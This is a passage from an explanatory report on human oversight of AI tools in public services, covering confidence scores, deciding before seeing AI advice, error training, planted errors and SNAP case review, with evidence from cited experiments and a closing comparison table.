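Developers display confidence scores to help people decide which outputs to check. The scores help only if they tend to be lower for wrong outputs, and Ahuja found that they were barely lower for wrong summaries. A score can also make people more suspicious of all outputs. In the experiment described earlier, people who saw a plain probability caught more wrong predictions than those who read a language model's explanation, but also rejected more correct ones. At the rates in that experiment, if a tool is wrong 10% of the time, people who see the probability would catch about two more errors per 100 predictions and reject seven or eight more correct predictions.

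In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants also saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure, but this made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, people who used it picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, with or without the confidence figure, while people without any AI did so 49% of the time.

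Explanations help mainly when they make an answer quick to verify, as in the maze experiments. They can also lead people to trust a tool too much. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate a model's accuracy.

### Deciding before the AI output appears

In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment, such as a checklist or a pause to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice. In one of their designs, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third they had to click a button to see it.

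Together, the three designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, and raised the share of correct answers in those cases from 8% to 27%. However, the published averages imply that people also rejected some right suggestions, because accuracy fell by about five percentage points when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 56% to 57%. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Results did not differ significantly between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

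A later experiment found that having people make their own prediction before seeing the AI's made overreliance worse. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict which of 15 students would drop out. The AI was wrong about four of them. One group saw the AI's prediction immediately, while the other made its own prediction first. The odds of accepting a wrong AI prediction were about 1.6 times as high in the group that predicted first. That group also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes for the whole study compared with 13.8, or about ten extra seconds per student.

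The two-step workflow changed how often people accepted wrong advice but had no overall effect on the trust they reported, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed this change. Overreliance rose in the two-step group with or without explanations. Reported trust in that group was higher among people who saw explanations (3.34 out of 5, against 3.09) and slightly lower among those who did not. People who felt they knew little about universities reported less trust but followed the AI just as much. Across all participants, reported trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI.

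In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) show that people can abandon a correct judgment after seeing an AI's wrong assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, a supposed AI gave an assessment that contradicted the statements. Of the 74 people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 49 gave the right rating. After seeing it, 32 did. Of the rest, ten adopted the AI's verdict and 32 chose "medium". The group's final accuracy, 43%, was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the AI's assessment first.

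The type of task may explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. In the meal task, the photograph showed the ingredient that the AI had missed. Nothing on the screen could prove whether a student would graduate, and Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a first choice were more open to advice. If so, deciding first should work better for summaries than for risk scores. But a first judgment gave little protection in the witness statement task, even though the statements also pointed clearly to one verdict.

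Other tests also have mixed results. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who made their own decision first agreed less often with an AI, but this doesn't show that they caught more of its errors. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

A narrower prompt may be more practical for drafting tools. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people using AI for writing tasks. The AI first produced a plan, and some participants had to answer a question about it before reviewing the draft. Asking what the plan assumed reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Participants thought a question about changing a step in the plan was more helpful, and asking both questions brought no clear benefit. Before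 reading a draft's wording, an adjudicator could similarly check whether it assumes that the claimant resigned.

For long files, making a complete first decision would take up most of the time the tool saves, because the official has to read the transcript. But recording that decision lets the agency see when an official changes it after seeing the AI output, and ask a colleague to look at the case. In the witness experiment, having a colleague review the changed ratings might have recovered many of the lost correct answers.

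### Practice with the tool's mistakes

Caseworkers can check more selectively if they know where a tool tends to fail, but many have had no chance to learn this. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that Allegheny County's screeners had little or no opportunity to learn about the risk score they use or how to work with it.

MIT News describes software that builds training from situations where people should not rely on an AI. It finds a group of similar cases and describes what they have in common, such as "ignore AI when it is a highway during the night". The trainee then sees an example, perhaps a blurry night-time photograph of a road, and either says whether it contains traffic lights or uses the AI's answer. If the trainee gets it wrong, the software shows the correct answer and how often people and the AI are right in such cases. At the end, trainees repeat the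 exercises they got wrong.

Training might teach a caseworker to re-check summaries of interviews in which the interpreter joined by phone. The training takes time but adds no time to later cases, and it can shift checks from safe outputs to risky ones. It doesn't work for everyone, though. In an experiment by Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), only around half of the crowd workers who went through a teaching phase correctly identified where the AI made errors, and those workers performed better as a result. An agency should therefore test staff after training instead of just recording their attendance.

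This kind of feedback requires a correct answer, which child-protection screening often lacks. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose teaching "critical use", which means weighing a prediction against what people know that is missing from the model's data. In their randomised online experiment, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI prediction. With practice, they came to disagree with the AI in much the same pattern as experienced workers. They explained their decisions using details from the case narratives, which were not part of the model's input.

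Critical use suits risk scores well because a score may leave out the allegation that a screener has to assess. Agencies would also need to teach screeners what goes into the score, which some in Douglas County had misunderstood. But novices who agree with experienced workers may still be wrong, and they could learn any prejudice those workers share.

### What managers can change

Training achieves little if staff have no time to use it. Suppose managers in the earlier asylum example set a new target assuming that the tool saves 55 minutes on every case. An official who still re-reads half the transcripts saves only 25, so they fall 30 minutes behind on each case, or two and a half hours a week if they decide five cases. They can catch up only by checking less or working longer. Managers should therefore base targets on the saving that remains after checking.

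Direct tests of giving caseworkers more time to check are hard to find. The extra time should let them look for omissions as well as trace statements, but the agency would give up part of the promised saving.

Officials also need to be able to override an output without being penalised for it. One way to allow this is to ask them for a line of reasoning on every decision, not just on overrides. At a minute a case, this would take an official with 40 cases a week about 40 minutes. It would make officials less likely to let an error pass once they had noticed it, though it wouldn't help them notice errors.

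The Catalan prison system shows why officials need to know a tool's track record. Its software, RisCanvi, rates how likely inmates are to reoffend, and officials confirm or change the rating. According to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of inmates rated high-risk go on to reoffend. The screen doesn't show the 18% figure, and officials who haven't seen it can't take it into account. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that officials defer too much, because the 18% covers only inmates rated high-risk.

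Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found, in three experiments set in a medical context, that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases. To know which outputs to check, however, people need more than a general warning, such as error rates published by case type.

The earlier tool summarised 1,000 interviews and got 50 wrong, 32 of them among the 100 interviews in a rarer language. If the team has time to check 100 summaries and finds 80% of the errors in those it checks, it will catch four errors on average, or 8% of the total, by choosing summaries at random. If it checks the rarer-language summaries instead, it will catch about 26, or 51%, in the same time. The agency still needs to sample the other 900, because they contain 18 errors and the pattern may change.

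Planted errors can keep staff alert as well as measure how many errors they catch. An official who handles ten outputs a week from a tool with a 2% error rate receives a wrong one about every five weeks. Adding one fictional file with a wrong output every two weeks would raise the share of wrong outputs to nearly 7%. This should help, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, provided that officials quickly learn what they missed. The official would review about 5% more outputs, and someone would have to prepare the test files. If some of the planted errors are missing facts, the exercise also trains officials to look for omissions, which few other measures do.

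This knowledge can become outdated when the supplier changes the model. An agency can prepare by keeping a set of closed interviews whose material facts reviewers have already agreed. When a new version arrives, reviewers trace the statements in each summary to the transcript and compare the summary with the agreed facts, without reading the transcript in full. If this takes 17 minutes a summary instead of 112, testing 200 summaries takes 57 hours instead of 373. Testing doesn't directly raise anyone's catch rate, but the agency can use the results to decide which error rates to republish and which exercises to replace.

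### Choosing cases for a second review

Agencies can also have someone else do a second check. In the US food-assistance programme, SNAP, some states have an experienced reviewer look over selected cases before benefits go out. No state has enough staff to re-check every detail. A 2025 federal law has made these reviews more urgent because, from October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefit costs if their overpayments and underpayments total 6% or more of benefits.

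Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates three ways to choose what to review, using errors that auditors found in a sample of real cases. Under risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and reviewers search chosen categories, such as earned income. Under AI-based review, a language model compares the documents with the caseworker's entries and flags specific discrepancies. In the combined method, reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

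The simulation assumes the following:

| | Risk-based search | AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 10 minutes per category | 5 minutes per flag |
| Chance that a review corrects an error | 50%, for all errors in the category | 80%, for the flagged error only |
| Errors it can find | Any in the categories searched | 80% of those visible in the case file |
| False alarms | Many searches may find no error | 20% of flags |

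This study simulated what reviewers would achieve if these figures were true, without having an AI read case files or reviewers check flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk-based review brought 25 and AI flags alone brought 19. Among the 25 jurisdictions where both the combined method and risk-based review succeeded, risk-based review cost a median of about seven times as much as the combined method.

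Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags and correct an average of 7.7 errors, or search six categories and succeed in only three, even if every category contained an error. Better risk scores can't close that gap, because risk-based review still cost three times as much when Chohlas-Wood used scores that identified exactly which cases contained errors.

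Ten minutes per category also looks too long. In a case study that the paper cites, experienced staff took less than five minutes to check both earned and unearned income, which would take 20 minutes in the simulation. With five minutes per category, the cost ratio falls from 7 to 3.5. If searches succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, it falls to 2.8. If checking a flag takes ten minutes, it falls to 4.2. Flags remain cheaper at the median in each of these tests, but the paper varies only one assumption at a time. If several were too favourable to flags, the advantage could be much smaller or disappear. The costs exclude building the AI system and correcting the errors it finds.

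### When reviewers look only where the AI points

In the combined method, reviewers check only what the AI flagged in a case. Suppose the flagged cases contain 100 errors, of which 60 are visible in the documents and the other 40 are not (for example, income from a job that the applicant never mentioned). If the AI flags 80% of the visible errors, it flags 48. If reviewers correct 80% of those, they fix about 38. About 62 errors remain, including 52 that reviewers never looked for because the AI didn't flag them.

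The review records would look much better than that, because they would show that most flags were right and that reviewers corrected most of the errors they saw. The other 52 errors would not appear in the records, so both reviewers and managers could come to trust the tool too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes the same danger in clinical work, where a psychologist may fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them, however many flags they see, but people may do worse after a long run of false alarms.

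Searching flagged cases more widely catches more errors but takes time. In the District of Columbia, reviewers needed to remove about 57% of the money paid in error to get below the threshold, but the combined method removed only 55%, partly because reviewers searched only the flagged categories of flagged cases. An alternative version that also searches the unflagged categories of those cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, but usually at a higher cost.

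A safeguard that takes less time is to search a random sample of flagged cases. At ten minutes a category, searching two extra categories in one case out of 20 adds an average of one minute per flagged case. Searching all 12 categories in the same sample adds an average of six minutes, more than it takes to check one flag. The two-category search could provide an estimate of how many errors the AI misses in the two categories that matter most, but it would correct few of them.

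The wording of a flag also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. When a biased AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, people kept to their own unbiased decisions. A benefits tool could therefore report that a payslip and an application show different wages without telling the reviewer to cut the benefit. Descriptive wording may protect against a bad flag, but it gives the reviewer no reason to look for a problem the AI missed.

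### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Evidence | Effect on catch rate | Time cost | Errors it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to quoted passages | Nava's prototypes, without measurements | Probably higher | Shorter checks | Invented or altered facts, wrong sources |
| Confidence scores | Online experiments and document tests | Higher only if scores separate right from wrong | Less if staff can safely skip some outputs | Errors the tool is unsure about |
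| Explanations | Online experiments | Often no better, unless they make checking easy | More to read | Errors that the explanation exposes |
| Deciding first | Conflicting experiments by Buçinca, Spillner, Agudo and their colleagues | Higher, lower or unclear | Seconds for short tasks, a full reading for long files | Errors the caseworker would not make alone |
| Asking what a plan assumes | One writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues | Probably higher | One short question | Misunderstood tasks |
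| Practice with real errors | Experiment by Mozannar and colleagues | Higher for about half of trainees | Training only | Errors in known weak spots |
| Critical-use training | Experiment by Kawakami and colleagues | Not measured | Training only | Facts missing from the model |
| Checking time in targets | Reasoning, no direct test | Probably higher | Part of the promised saving | All kinds, including omissions |
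| Overrides without penalty | Indirect field evidence | Unknown | About a minute if every decision needs a reason | Errors staff notice but let pass |
| Error rates by case type | Indirect, from experiments on warnings | Higher for the same checking time | Regular audits | Errors concentrated in some cases |
| Routine planted errors | Indirect, from research on rare errors | Probably higher | Preparing and reviewing test files | Rare errors and omissions |
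| Re-testing after a model change | Reasoning, no direct test | Helps prevent a fall | About 57 hours in the example | New kinds of error |
| AI flags with risk scores | Simulation by Chohlas-Wood | Flags lead to correction of 64% of visible errors, by assumption | 5 minutes per flag, by assumption | Discrepancies visible in the file |
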